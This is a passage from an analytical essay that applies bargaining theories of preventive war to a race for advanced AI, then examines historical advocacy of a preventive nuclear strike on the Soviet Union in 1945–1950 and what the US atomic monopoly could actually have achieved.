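Powell concludes that large, rapid shifts in power cause wars of this kind. A small lead usually means a small shift, because a rival three months behind already has most of the strength it will have when it draws level. Under Powell's condition, such a leader would attack only if it expected the fight to destroy very little of what was at stake. An open war between the United States and China would almost certainly destroy more than 5% of what they were fighting over. A covert cyberattack might destroy less, provided the rival did not find out who was responsible and retaliate.

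Nuclear weapons make the shift even smaller, because a rival that can destroy a few cities is fairly safe whichever side has the better AI. In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon considers the fears that AGI will suddenly produce decisive weapons and that it will change the global balance of power. He judges that neither outcome is likely enough to justify preemptive attacks or an intensive arms race.

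States can sometimes avoid the commitment problem. Fearon notes that a rising state may want to give up some sources of its new strength if this saves it from attack. In nineteenth-century Europe, states that gained territory were expected to let others make matching gains, and sometimes did. A rival in AI could similarly hand over chips or let the leader's inspectors into its data centres. Giving up knowledge, or a model that somebody could have copied, would be harder.

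### When a small lead still creates pressure

A lead of months can still produce the kind of large shift in power that Powell describes, because a fast takeoff may put the leader far ahead just before its rival catches up. The leader may also expect a large shift if it thinks the rival will overtake it, perhaps because the rival has more electricity and factories. The leader's incentive to strike depends on how much power it expects to lose, which the present gap indicates only roughly.

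A first-strike advantage can also cause war, even between equals. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot. Suppose two AI powers are equally matched and neither expects to decline, but each would win 60% of the time if it attacked first and 40% if the other did. By Powell's version of the condition, no peaceful division of the stake is stable if war would destroy less than about 17% of it.

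A first-strike advantage is relevant to cyberattacks, where a surprise attack might disable the systems the victim would use to respond. But Fearon doubts that such advantages often cause war by themselves. Many European leaders in July 1914 believed strongly in the advantage of attacking first, yet they had lived in peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks first-strike advantages mostly make other disputes harder to settle, because fewer agreements are safe for both sides.

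### What the model leaves out

In these models, the leader knows its own and its rival's chances exactly, but a real leader has to guess, and the rival may be unable to correct a bad guess. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even. Japan had much better intelligence about both armies, but Russia would not have believed a bare claim of Japanese strength, and explaining how Japan planned to win might have ruined the plan. A rival laboratory with a powerful unreleased model would be in a similar position. It could prove its strength by revealing the security holes it had found, but the leader would then close them.

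The models also have only two players. A real leader has to stop several laboratories and at least one foreign state, and it gains little if one of them survives. An attack with an independent 80% chance of stopping each of three rivals would stop all three only about half the time. Companies and governments that the leader did not attack would have to judge whether they would be attacked next.

The largest omission is the risk of extinction. If the shift is again from 0.45 to 0.5, with δ = 0.9, and war reduces the leader's payoff by 3, attacking is worth 2.5 and waiting is worth 2.8, so the leader waits. But if the rival's AI might kill everyone before the next period, and an attack would remove this danger, the leader does better to attack once the chance of extinction exceeds one in six, even though its lead is as small as before.

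The extinction argument is probably the best reply to the claim that a small lead removes the incentive to strike. It assumes that the attack would end the danger and that the leader's own AI is safe, and a small lead makes both assumptions doubtful. It also leaves out the rival's interests. Fearon's model treats one side's peacetime gain as the other's loss, but both sides would die if either built an AI nobody could control. A rival that believed in the danger would have its own reason to slow down, and might agree to inspections to be sure that the leader was slowing down too. The argument therefore supports an attack mainly against rivals who cannot be persuaded of the danger, and a leader in a hurry may not try very hard to persuade its rivals.

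### How likely an attack over AI is

The most direct study of the question comes from RAND, an American research organization. In a working paper of May 2025, Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, built a framework for judging when a state might attack to stop a rival's AGI or protect its own lead. They applied it to three scenarios. The framework has four variables:

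- the kind of shift in power that the state expects
- how well the available forms of attack would work
- what they would cost
- whether the state thinks conflict with the rival is inevitable

Conflict in this sense includes extreme demands from a rival that has become stronger, which is the bad peace in Fearon's theory. Fearon gives much less attention to whether an attack would work at all, and in his model the winner of a war takes everything. For AI, this question may be the most important of the four, since destroying a data centre doesn't remove what the rival's researchers know.

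Burdette and Demelash concluded that war is unlikely, but more likely to be started to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The final version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps this finding but applies the comparison to "preventive attacks" instead of preventive war. This change is useful because a state could sabotage a rival's data centre without starting a war. One likely reason that preserving a monopoly is the stronger motive is that a state with a monopoly has better means of attack and more to lose.

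According to the passages that Clark quotes from the final version, the danger is greatest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, that the change will be fast, and that the benefits of being first will last. A leader whose rivals will catch up within months has little reason to expect lasting benefits, but it might hope to create them by attacking. Burdette and Demelash also suggest that states make attacks less attractive by spreading their data centres out, protecting them better and building spare capacity.

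Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) put more weight on attacks by states that are behind. They describe a form of deterrence in which rivals respond to any state's aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI with preventive sabotage. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual reasons for racing also make the race dangerous. If superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage and states care most about survival, the state that is behind has a strong reason to stop its rival from building it. The LessWrong essay, which relies on Fearon's commitment problem, also argues that there is a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence.

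Rendall and colleagues are more doubtful that governments would go to war over this. Politicians may regard superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not destroy a programme, and the data centres that matter most are in the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons. It is hard to imagine either country risking nuclear war to stop something that looks harmless. They make an exception for a visible intelligence explosion, in which the other side's AI is obviously improving itself very quickly. A government might then accept the kind of risk the United States took during the Cuban missile crisis.

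These positions differ largely over what leaders will believe. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that fear of a disarming strike could lead to a preventive attack even if a disarming strike were technically impossible. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, expects China to follow American progress closely and doubts that American projects can keep their technical work secret. But it notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that current methods will lead to superintelligence. If they remain sceptical, they will feel less pressure to attack, but they may be slower to take an American warning about extinction seriously.

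Two other RAND studies model the race as a formal game. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries choose at the same time between a normal pace and a faster one that neglects safety, and exactly one of them builds AGI first. If the prize for being first exceeds the perceived risk of hurrying, both tend to hurry, even when both would be better off if neither did. If the risk seems larger than the prize, cooperation becomes more stable, although they may still race. Neither country can attack the other in the model.

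Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the competition between the United States and China as a game. In the simplest version, the two countries end up sabotaging each other, although cooperation would produce the most economic growth. Decisive new weapons, repeated rounds and the option of a preemptive strike each make the situation less stable. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds risks that accumulate for both countries, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it.

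Root's result does not necessarily contradict Burdette and Demelash's low estimate of the probability of war, because sabotage need not lead to war and a game's result depends on the payoffs its designer chooses. The games are better evidence about what would change the incentives than about how likely an attack is. On incentives, Root's model supports the objection to the extinction argument. A danger that both sides recognize gives them a reason to cooperate, and an attack is only one way to reduce that danger.

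## Who argued for preventive war against the Soviet Union, and why

From 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. It expected to lose this monopoly within a few years, so the Soviet Union was the kind of rising rival that Fearon and Powell describe. Some Americans and Britons argued that the United States should attack, or at least threaten to, while the monopoly lasted. Gentile's *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (2000) quotes the strategist Bernard Brodie, who remembered preventive war as a live issue before 1950 for "a very small but earnest minority" of Americans. In Britain the idea attracted the philosopher Bertrand Russell and, according to the Office of Net Assessment's *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a study for the Pentagon, Winston Churchill. Gilbert's *Preempt or Prevent* reports that American officials were still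 considering preventive war in 1953, after the monopoly had ended, when a committee under the retired general James Doolittle took up the question.

These people wanted different things. Some wanted the United States to attack at once. Russell wanted it to threaten war and to fight only if the Soviet Union refused international control of atomic weapons. Others wanted the president to be ready to strike first once a Soviet attack seemed to be coming. An immediate attack and Russell's ultimatum were both preventive in the terms of RAND's *Striking First* (2006), because they meant fighting sooner rather than later. Striking first against a coming attack was preemptive in principle, but some of its supporters counted even ordinary Soviet rearmament as a coming attack.

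### Bertrand Russell's ultimatum

Russell was famous for opposing the First World War, but he had never opposed all wars, and he supported the war against Hitler. After 1945 he thought Stalin's Soviet Union had taken over the role of Nazi Germany. He had favoured appeasing Hitler in the 1930s, which he came to see as a mistake, and he did not want to repeat it. He also saw the Soviet Union as the main obstacle to the world government he wanted.

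On 1 September 1945, Bertrand Russell wrote to a friend, Gamel Brenan, that the world could be saved only if America made war on Russia within two years and used the atomic bomb to establish a world empire. He added that he "should not dream of advocating" this. Seven weeks later, in the magazine *Cavalcade*, he proposed a world confederation that the Soviet Union would be invited to join. If it still refused after having time to think, he considered war justified, and he remarked that "a *casus belli* would not be difficult to find". Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, points out that the article set four conditions for such a war: peaceful persuasion had failed, the war could be won without complete exhaustion, the world government would be democratic, and the aim was a system that made later wars less likely.

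Perkins found more than a dozen public statements by Russell about war with Russia between 1945 and 1948. The table lists some of the main ones, along with the private letter of May 1948 and a 1949 article.

| Date | What Russell proposed | Did he expect the Soviet Union to give in? |
|---|---|---|
| October 1945, *Cavalcade* | Join a confederation or, in the end, face war | He gave no estimate |
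| December 1947, speech to the Royal Empire Society | Join a Western alliance or face war | Probably |
| March 1948, *The New Leader* | The same kind of threat | "No opinion" |
| May 1948, letter to Walter Marseille | The same threat, with war worthwhile if it failed | No |
| June 1948, *Dagens Nyheter* | An invitation and stronger Western defences, without an ultimatum | Refusal was "all too likely" |
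| November 1948, Westminster School | A stronger Western alliance | He hoped its strength would deter an attack |
| September 1949, *The New Leader* | Insist on international control, to the point of war if necessary | He thought Western strength would make it more amenable |

The last article appeared five days after the Soviet test, before the West had learned of it.

Russell's letter to Marseille, a psychiatrist in Berkeley, California, is the harshest of these texts. Russell expected a war to leave Western Europe "lost to civilization for centuries" but thought war worthwhile "even at such a price". He wrote that communism "must be wiped out" and that he did not think the Russians would yield without war. But even here he saw a reason for delay, writing that it would be an immeasurable boon if waiting made it possible to defend the Western lines in Germany and Italy.

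Russell's talk at Westminster School in London on 20 November 1948 caused most of the later controversy. He told his audience that the West should become so strong that the Russians would see they could not win a war. When someone asked about Britain's chances of surviving another war, Russell answered that there were three alternatives "if the present aggressive Russian policy was persisted in". The West could fight before Russia had the bomb and win fairly quickly, fight afterwards and win only after frightful carnage, or submit. He dismissed submission as unthinkable and said that the choice between the other two seemed clear to him.

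*The Observer* ran the headline "Fight Before Russia Finds Atom Bomb". Nigel Lawson, a pupil at the school who later became Britain's chancellor of the exchequer, remembered Russell advocating a nuclear attack. When the editor of Russell's letters replied that Lawson had forgotten the "if", Lawson answered that Russell had expected the Soviet policy to continue. Lawson's answer has some support, since Russell had written in April 1948 that he expected a war because he did not believe anyone could persuade the Russians they would lose.

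Perkins defends the more peaceful reading by pointing out that Russell also talked about re-educating the Russians over some thirty years. But those remarks fit an occupation after victory at least as well as a long peace. Russell suggested starting in the schools, and it is hard to see how the West could have taught in Soviet schools without first winning a war or gaining Stalin's consent. In the same talk, Russell said that the Western alliance "must impose itself upon the whole world".

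### Advocacy of war or a conditional threat

In 1984 the philosopher Douglas Lackey described Russell's *Cavalcade* article as a fairly straightforward call for preventive nuclear war. He argued that demanding the end of Soviet sovereignty was hardly setting a condition. Perkins thought this unfair, because Russell wanted the Soviet Union to give up only the right to arm and make war, and would have let it stay socialist. In Perkins's view, Russell never called for unconditional war. From 1945 to 1947 Russell publicly called for war unless the Soviet Union accepted international control, and said it would probably accept. In the letter to Marseille he made the same proposal but expected the Soviet Union to refuse. Perkins thinks this difference matters morally, because a person who expects a threat to work is not recommending something he believes will lead to war.

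Lackey (1996), in *Reply to Perkins on "Conditional Preventive War"*, rejects both distinctions. He argues that every intentional act has conditions, so no war is purely unconditional. To show that low odds don't excuse a bad intention, he imagines a serial killer who has resolved to murder the next girl he meets in a pink polka dot dress, and who is no better for thinking such a meeting unlikely. Lackey argues that the real chance of the condition being met is what matters, and that Russell knew very little about how Stalin would react. He also doubts that the threat could have been both safe and effective. Stalin would have believed it only if President Truman had committed himself publicly and irrevocably, so the policy would have been either an ineffective bluff or a "murderous commitment".

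A third philosopher, Blitz, argues in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* that Russell never publicly advocated preventive war in any form and only wanted to threaten war to prevent one. Blitz compares him to a police officer who warns a suspect about the death penalty to get a confession, unlike a prosecutor who asks for the death penalty after the verdict because he wants it imposed.

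Perkins, in *Russell and Preventive War*, replied that this makes the policy sound too mild, as if the worst the Soviet Union could suffer was a threat. Russell told a BBC interviewer in 1959 that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called". In *Reply to Ray Perkins on Russell's Conditional Threat of War*, Blitz adjusted his wording but kept his distinction. He added that a government should decide first whether the enemy has broken the condition and then, separately, whether to fight, because circumstances may have changed in the meantime. This is sensible advice for the side making the threat, but it also weakens the threat, since an enemy that knows about the second decision may refuse the demand and wait for that decision.

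Some simple arithmetic helps with the question of how much the expected Soviet answer mattered. Let E be the harm of an early war and L the harm of a later one. Let p be the chance of the later war if the West makes no threat, and q the chance that the Soviet Union gives in to an ultimatum. If giving in or losing would end the danger for good, the ultimatum does less harm when

(1 − q) × E < p × L

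In the early 1950s Bertrand Russell put the odds of war at six to four, a probability of about 0.6. Suppose he thought a later war would be five times as bad as an early one. The expected harm of waiting would then be three times the harm of an early war, while the expected harm of an ultimatum could be no greater than that of an early war. The ultimatum would therefore be the better choice even if the Soviet Union were certain to refuse.

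This may explain how Russell could at first expect the Soviet Union to give in, and later expect it to refuse, without changing his mind about the threat. Perkins's distinction therefore matters more for deciding how much to blame Russell than for judging the policy, which was equally dangerous whatever he expected. "Conditional threat of war" is still a fair description of his public position up to early 1948, because that position gave the Soviet Union a way to avoid attack. The letter to Marseille kept the condition, but Russell no longer expected the Soviet Union to meet it, and the letter comes very close to advocating war.

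Blitz himself finds a gap in Russell's plan. The diplomat George Kennan, who proposed patient containment of the Soviet Union, had warned in 1947 that tactless threats could leave Soviet leaders unable to back down even if they saw good reason to. Russell apparently never answered this warning. Albert Einstein, who also wanted a world government, suggested inviting the Soviet Union to join and going ahead without it if it refused.

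### Russell's denials

Eight days after the Westminster talk, Russell wrote in *The Observer* that he had not urged immediate war, only readiness to use force. In his 1950 Nobel lecture he joked that anyone advocating preventive war should spend two hours a day in a pool with mechanical sharks. In 1951 he admitted that he had once hoped threats would make the Soviet Union accept the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. In 1953 he called the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war "a Communist invention".

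Marseille published the 1948 letter in 1954. When the BBC interviewer asked Russell in 1959 whether he had advocated preventive war, he said it was "entirely true". He explained soon afterwards that he had completely forgotten favouring the threat of such a war. In his autobiography he mentions only the letter and the Westminster talk, and describes the advice as casual.

Ronald Clark, one of Russell's biographers, concluded that Russell was trying to hide a warlike period. Perkins thinks Russell's early denials were accurate if preventive war meant an immediate attack. He finds Russell's claim that he forgot hard to believe, because Russell had admitted to the threats in print in 1951. Perkins suspects that Russell really had forgotten the letter to Marseille and then made it sound milder than it was, because by 1954 he was becoming a leader of the peace movement. According to Blitz, the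 hydrogen bomb had made threatening war as disastrous as starting it, and Russell lost track of the distinction between the two because it no longer had any practical use.

Perkins better explains why Russell's later accounts leave out his expectation that the Russians would refuse, while Blitz better explains why Russell sometimes admitted to more than he had done. Either way, what Russell wrote between 1945 and 1949 is much better evidence of his views than his later recollections.

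### Officers and officials

Perkins contrasts Russell with the American military, which he says drew up plans for surprise nuclear attacks under names such as Broiler. Gentile, a military historian, notes that preventive war never became official policy and describes Broiler as a plan for a fast atomic offensive if war came. By that account, Broiler did not propose starting a war. The clearest official proposal for striking first came from the board that evaluated Operation Crossroads, the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini Atoll.

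Karl Compton, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, headed the board. In its final report in December 1947, the board warned that atomic bombs combined with biological and chemical weapons could "depopulate vast areas of the earth's surface". Because an enemy might attack by surprise, the board wanted the United States to revise its "traditional attitudes toward what constitutes acts of aggression". It also wanted the armed forces to be ready to take the offensive before a potential enemy could do significant damage.

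The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, agreed that Truman should consider this and bracketed the relevant paragraphs for him. In a covering letter, James Forrestal, the secretary of defense, explained that new legislation would redefine aggression and that the president would have a duty, after consulting the cabinet, to order atomic retaliation to prevent an atomic attack. Forrestal used the word "retaliation" even though the American strike would come first, and Gentile thinks he chose it to avoid fully endorsing preventive war.

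This was formally preemption, but what it permitted depended on how early an attack could be said to have begun. General Orvil Anderson had already defined that point very broadly. In a 1947 report on the air war against Japan, he wrote that an enemy commits an act of war when it "builds a military force intended for our eventual destruction", and that destroying the force is therefore defence. Under this definition, a Soviet bomber factory would justify an attack, and preemption would be no different in practice from attacking at once.

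Truman never adopted the idea. He wrote in his memoirs that "you don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace". The Office of Net Assessment study cites Americans' moral aversion to starting wars as the most important reason the United States did not exploit its nuclear monopoly. It also gives some weight to Kennan's view that Stalin was less of an adventurer than Hitler.

Admiral Ralph Ofstie, who had served with the Crossroads board, went further in a classified memorandum of April 1948. According to Gentile, he strongly advocated a preventive war fought largely with nuclear weapons, and he hinted at a surprise attack with bacteria if the Soviet Union seemed to intend one. Ofstie and Anderson had opposed each other over whether the Navy's aircraft or the Air Force's had done more to defeat Japan, so the rivalry between the services doesn't explain why they agreed about preventive war. The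 memorandum didn't visibly harm Ofstie's career, and he later commanded the Sixth Fleet in the Mediterranean.

General George Kenney made the most detailed military case. On 29 April 1950 he wrote to the Air Force chief of staff, Hoyt Vandenberg, from the Air University, the Air Force's centre for officer education. That same month, the planning paper NSC 68 advised the government against preventive war. Kenney thought the Soviet Union might have 300 atomic bombs by the middle of 1952. He expected the United States to lose Europe if it waited to be attacked, and he doubted that American air defences would stop the first wave of bombers. The only way to be certain of winning, he wrote, was "to take the offensive as soon as possible". He argued that this would not be preventive war, since the two countries were already at war. He admitted that the decision was beyond Vandenberg's control but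 hoped that something could be done to educate the public.

Four months after that letter, during the Korean War, Secretary of the Navy Francis Matthews said something similar in public. In a speech at the Boston Navy Yard, he called on Americans to do whatever peace required, including "instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". His wording is closer to Russell's ultimatum than to Kenney's surprise attack, but he named no terms that the Soviet Union could have accepted. The State Department immediately disavowed the speech and said it had not cleared it. The National Guardian (1950), a left-wing weekly, pointed out that the Defense Department had cleared it. It also quoted a report in *The New York Times* that some other officials in the armed service departments and some members of Congress shared Matthews's views. The administration then had Ambassador Philip Jessup attack the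 idea of dropping atomic bombs on Russia.

Hearne (1950), Ireland's envoy in Washington, in *Aggressors for Peace*, suggested to his government a milder reading of the speech, in which Matthews might have been thinking of a case where Soviet-inspired wars had scattered American forces over several fronts. Hearne also reported that many people in the Pentagon believed Russia had been at war with the West since 1944. Matthews kept his post until 1951 and then became ambassador to Ireland. He had told Hearne before the speech that the embassy was his great ambition, so the move may not have been the punishment it looks like.

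Anderson spoke out days after Matthews. He had directed bombing operations over Germany and now ran the Air War College in Alabama. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Maj. Gen. Orvil A. Anderson*, he gave a local reporter an interview that he thought was off the record. Time's *Background For War* quotes him as saying that if he had the order, he could "break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week". The Air & Space Forces Magazine profile adds that in his lectures he always limited such an attack to cases where diplomacy had failed and war was inevitable.

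Vandenberg removed Anderson from the college. Time reported that his new command was a training wing for aircraft mechanics and other ground crew in Wichita Falls, Texas. Anderson declined the transfer and retired in December 1950. Brodie wrote to him that the affair had put his view before the country more forcefully than would otherwise have been possible.

Vandenberg had not removed Kenney after receiving his letter in the spring. Kenney had written in confidence, while Anderson had openly contradicted the government's policy and, according to Gentile, terrified the public. Officers who wanted to keep their posts had good reason to be discreet, so more officers probably supported preventive war than said so publicly.

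The most quoted remark is attributed to John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped to found game theory. In Blitz's version it begins "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" and then makes a similar argument about the hour. Blitz took it from William Poundstone's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, which took it from a biography by Steve Heims, which cites an article by Clay Blair in *Life* magazine from February 1957, the month von Neumann died. Because the original source is a journalist's report rather than von Neumann's own writing, it is reasonable evidence that he had a reputation for wanting an early attack but weak evidence for his exact words.

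If the quotation is accurate, von Neumann's position differed from Russell's because it gave the Soviet Union no way to avoid being bombed. Poundstone thinks the two men differed only in degree. Von Neumann's reputation did not hurt his career, and President Eisenhower later appointed him to the Atomic Energy Commission.

### The premises they shared

All of them thought that the American advantage was at its peak and would shrink. *Time* argued in 1950 that the United States would probably go on making more bombs than the Soviet Union, but that this would matter less and less, because 500 bombs could be as decisive as 50,000. However, their estimates of when the advantage would peak kept moving later. Russell gave America two years in 1945 and another year or two at the end of 1947, and even after the Soviet Union had the bomb, Kenney and *Time* still thought the present was the best moment.

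They also expected, or at least hoped for, a short war. Russell thought that a war fought while only one side had atomic bombs might be short enough to avoid "utter ruin", and Anderson spoke of a week. Kenney was less confident. He thought a long war would end in stalemate and destroy civilization, and he hoped a heavy enough first blow would make the Soviet Union accept terms. The advocates expected both the large shift in power and the limited destruction that favour an attack in Powell's model.

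Advocates of preventive war also expected the Soviet Union to attack or dominate the West once it was strong enough. Russell thought Stalin had inherited Hitler's ambition to rule the world. Many officers assumed that the Soviet Union would open a war with a surprise attack on American cities, which Gentile calls "reverse-preventive war". They were attributing their own reasoning to the enemy, and could then present an American first strike as self-defence.

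Finally, advocates expected victory to bring lasting order. This was the centre of Russell's argument, since he wanted the war, if it came, to produce a world government. Matthews also spoke of a world at peace. The officers said much less about the aftermath. Kenney's letter goes into detail about airfields, fuel stocks and promotion boards, but covers the aftermath in a single phrase, "a real peace".

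## What the atomic monopoly could have achieved

Advocates of preventive war expected the monopoly to bring a quick victory, but few of them knew how many bombs the United States had. The number was so secret that even the officers who wrote the war plans had to guess it. In 1946 the planners proposed dropping 196 atomic bombs on 20 Soviet cities. The United States had nine at the time, according to the Air & Space Forces Association's *The Early War Plans* (2012).

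### Bombs and aircraft

The American figures below come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*, a 1990s fact sheet. The Soviet figures are estimates from CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a table posted by an Indian disarmament coalition. They are less reliable because the same table overstates the American arsenal, in some years by more than a factor of two.

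| Year | American bombs | Combined yield in megatons | Soviet bombs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 | 5 |
| 1952 | 841 | 49.95 | 50 |
| 1954 | 1,703 | 339.01 | 150 |

For most of the monopoly, the United States had very little to attack with. When Russell proposed his ultimatum at the Royal Empire Society in December 1947, the American arsenal was probably still smaller than the 50 bombs counted for 1948. The monopoly ended before the arsenal could support a large campaign.

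Aircraft were also scarce. According to Battle's *Atomic Cowboys* (2026), 22 bombers could carry the bomb in 1947. They belonged to Strategic Air Command, set up in 1946 for long-range bombing, but the civilian Atomic Energy Commission kept the bombs. The command's commander was George Kenney, the general who in 1950 urged the Air Force to take the offensive against the Soviet Union. The Air Force had replaced him in October 1948 because it was unhappy with the command's readiness.

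The force grew quickly under his successor, Curtis LeMay. In a briefing for the Air Force's senior commanders, Strategic Air Command (1950) reported 512 bombers, half of which could carry atomic bombs. On the sixth day of a war, 201 bombers would take off from Britain and ten from North America to attack 32 targets. Most would carry no atomic bomb and would fly along to confuse the Soviet defences. The command hoped to attack all 123 targets on its list within 30 days if it could keep using its British bases.

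The officers who gave the briefing admitted that they had enough information to attack only 60 of the 123 targets, and that the other 63 would have to be photographed first. They also acknowledged that no fighters could escort the bombers over long distances, and that three of the eight British bases had runways too short for the B-29, the older of the two main bombers. According to Battle, official evaluators had found two months earlier that the command could support only a third of the flights in the war plan. The evaluators expected it to lose half its bombers in a daylight raid and a third in a night raid.

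These plans assumed that the Soviet Union would start the war. An American government that chose its own date could have moved the aircraft and bombs to Britain beforehand, which would have removed much of the six-day delay. But it would have needed British permission or a good cover story, and reconnaissance flights over 63 Soviet targets would have been hard to explain. Kenney thought the difficulty of responding quickly to a Soviet attack was another reason to reconsider attacking first.

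### The Harmon Report

In October 1948 the secretary of defense asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff what an atomic offensive would do to the Soviet Union. They gave the question to a committee of two officers from each service under General Hubert Harmon. The committee studied Trojan, the war plan then in force, in which the Air Force would attack 70 Soviet cities in about 30 days. The Air & Space Forces Association says the plan called for 133 bombs, including eight for Moscow and seven for Leningrad, while Battle gives 147. Either number was more than twice the 1948 stockpile.

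*Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, by Harmon, Rice and colleagues (12 May 1949), predicted that the attack would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, though the Soviet Union could repair some of the damage. Oil refining would suffer most, and aviation fuel would soon run short. Of the 28 million people living in the target cities, as many as 2.7 million would die and another 4 million would be injured or otherwise harmed.

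The committee did not expect the bombing to make the Soviet Union surrender or to break the leadership's hold on the population. It thought the bombing would confirm what most Soviet citizens had heard from their government about foreign powers and increase their will to fight. Recent history supported this judgment. The Soviet Union had won the war against Germany despite losing around 27 million people, ten times the committee's highest estimate of deaths from the bombing.

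The committee also concluded that the bombing would not seriously slow the first Soviet advances into Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East. The Soviet armies would weaken later, as fuel and equipment ran out. The bombing would provoke the Soviet Union to retaliate as heavily as it could, with any weapons of mass destruction it had.

All of these estimates assumed that every bomb would reach its target, because the Joint Chiefs were studying the chances of delivery separately. Battle gives bomber loss rates for the following year, which show roughly how much this assumption matters. If damage is proportional to the number of bombs delivered, and every lost bomber goes down before it reaches its target, the loss of industry would be 20 to 27% in night raids and 15 to 20% in daylight. The true loss of industry would probably be somewhat larger, because some of the lost bombers would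 go down after dropping their bombs.

Harmon and colleagues still thought the bomb was the only means of doing serious damage quickly, and they wanted the United States to be able to deliver as many bombs as possible at the start of a war. The Joint Chiefs accepted most of the report but pointed out that the average figure for industry understated the damage to the most important targets, such as oil. They also reasonably regarded the conclusions about Soviet morale as informed opinions on a subject that nobody could evaluate firmly. The committee saw one opportunity. It expected the bombing to cause a psychological crisis in the Soviet Union, which the Allies could exploit if their armed forces acted promptly. But Allied armies could not have done this, because their own plans had them retreating across Europe at the time.

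### Offtackle and the loss of Western Europe

American planners in the late 1940s believed they were hopelessly outnumbered on land. In Pincher, a 1946 plan, they counted 113 Soviet and 84 satellite divisions against 17 Western ones. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista later argued that such counts made the Soviet army look much stronger than it was, because many of its divisions were far below full strength. Even so, nobody in Washington was confident of holding continental Europe. In the official history, *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy, 1947-1949*, Condit (1996) blames tight budgets for a strategy that accepted the initial loss of Western Europe and East Asia.

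The Joint Chiefs approved the next war plan, Offtackle, in December 1949, and it assumed the Harmon committee's conclusion was right. The historian David Holloway describes the plan's stages in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*. The Soviet Union would attack in Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, bomb Britain, and attempt some air attacks on the United States. American bombing would not stop these offensives. The Western Allies would be too weak to hold Western Europe, so they would defend Britain and try to keep a foothold in North Africa, much as in 1942. From there they would bomb the Soviet Union, build up their forces and eventually land on the continent again. They expected to win the war through campaigns like those of 1944 and 1945.

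Battle adds that the planners wanted to drop 220 atomic bombs on 104 cities in the first stage. Offtackle therefore called for far more atomic bombs than the advocates of preventive war could have had in 1946 or 1947, and the planners still expected the war to last years. Holloway concludes from the limited evidence available that Soviet planners in 1950 expected much the same kind of war, in which an American atomic offensive would fail to defeat the Soviet Union and a Soviet advance would drive the Western powers out of Europe and the Middle East.

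If the United States had attacked, the Soviet Union could have inflicted a heavy loss on it without reaching American cities, by occupying the Western European countries that the United States most wanted to protect. Time magazine made this objection in 1950, judging that Western Europe would be worth more to the Soviet Union than all the targets in Russia that American bombs could destroy. In Powell's model, war is worthwhile only if it destroys a small enough share of the stake. Western Europe was a large part of the stake, and liberating it would have meant fighting across it for the second time in a decade.

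A more modest aim would have been to wreck only the Soviet atomic programme. This was most attractive before August 1949, when the Soviet Union had no hidden bombs that a strike could miss. It would have taken fewer bombs, but the United States would have had to know where the reactors and laboratories were. Battle notes that the United States had no spies in the Soviet Union before 1949, and that the air force relied heavily on interviews with former soldiers who had fought there. Even after a successful raid, the Soviet army could still have advanced, and most of the Soviet physicists could have started again.

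### Misjudging Soviet progress

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. By Holloway's account, this was twenty months later than the target its government had set in 1946, but several years earlier than the CIA thought probable. American war planners also expected the bomb later than it came. In 1948 they drew up Bushwacker, a plan for a war in 1952, on the assumption that the Soviet Union would still have no atomic bomb. A government that had decided to use the monopoly at the last safe moment would have waited too long, and would not have known this until some weeks after the test.

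After the test, Americans began to overestimate the Soviet arsenal. In September 1950 *Time* guessed that the Soviet Union had more than 10 bombs but fewer than 60. CNDP gives five for that year. The Soviet Union had not produced enough plutonium for a second bomb until 1 November 1949, or for a third until 28 December. Kenney feared that it would have 300 bombs by the middle of 1952, but it probably had between 25 and 50. *Time* also reported that most military men thought the Soviet Union might soon have a couple of hundred bombs, a number it reached in about 1955.

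The monopoly ended sooner than Americans expected, but their superiority in numbers lasted much longer than they feared. These errors could easily have led to a war for the wrong reason. Someone who believed Kenney's figure would have thought there were perhaps two years left to act. There was actually more time, although even five bombs could have destroyed parts of several Allied cities if Soviet bombers had got through.

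American actions also affected how long the lead lasted. The Soviet project was small until August 1945. Stalin saw the bombing of Hiroshima as a move against the Soviet Union, intended to deprive it of gains in the Far East and strengthen the American position in the postwar settlement. On 20 August, two weeks after the attack, he signed a decree putting a special committee under Lavrentiy Beria, his secret police chief, in charge of building a bomb, and the project became a crash programme. Stalin would probably have wanted a bomb anyway, since he had spies inside the American project, so Hiroshima seems to have sped up the Soviet effort rather than caused it.

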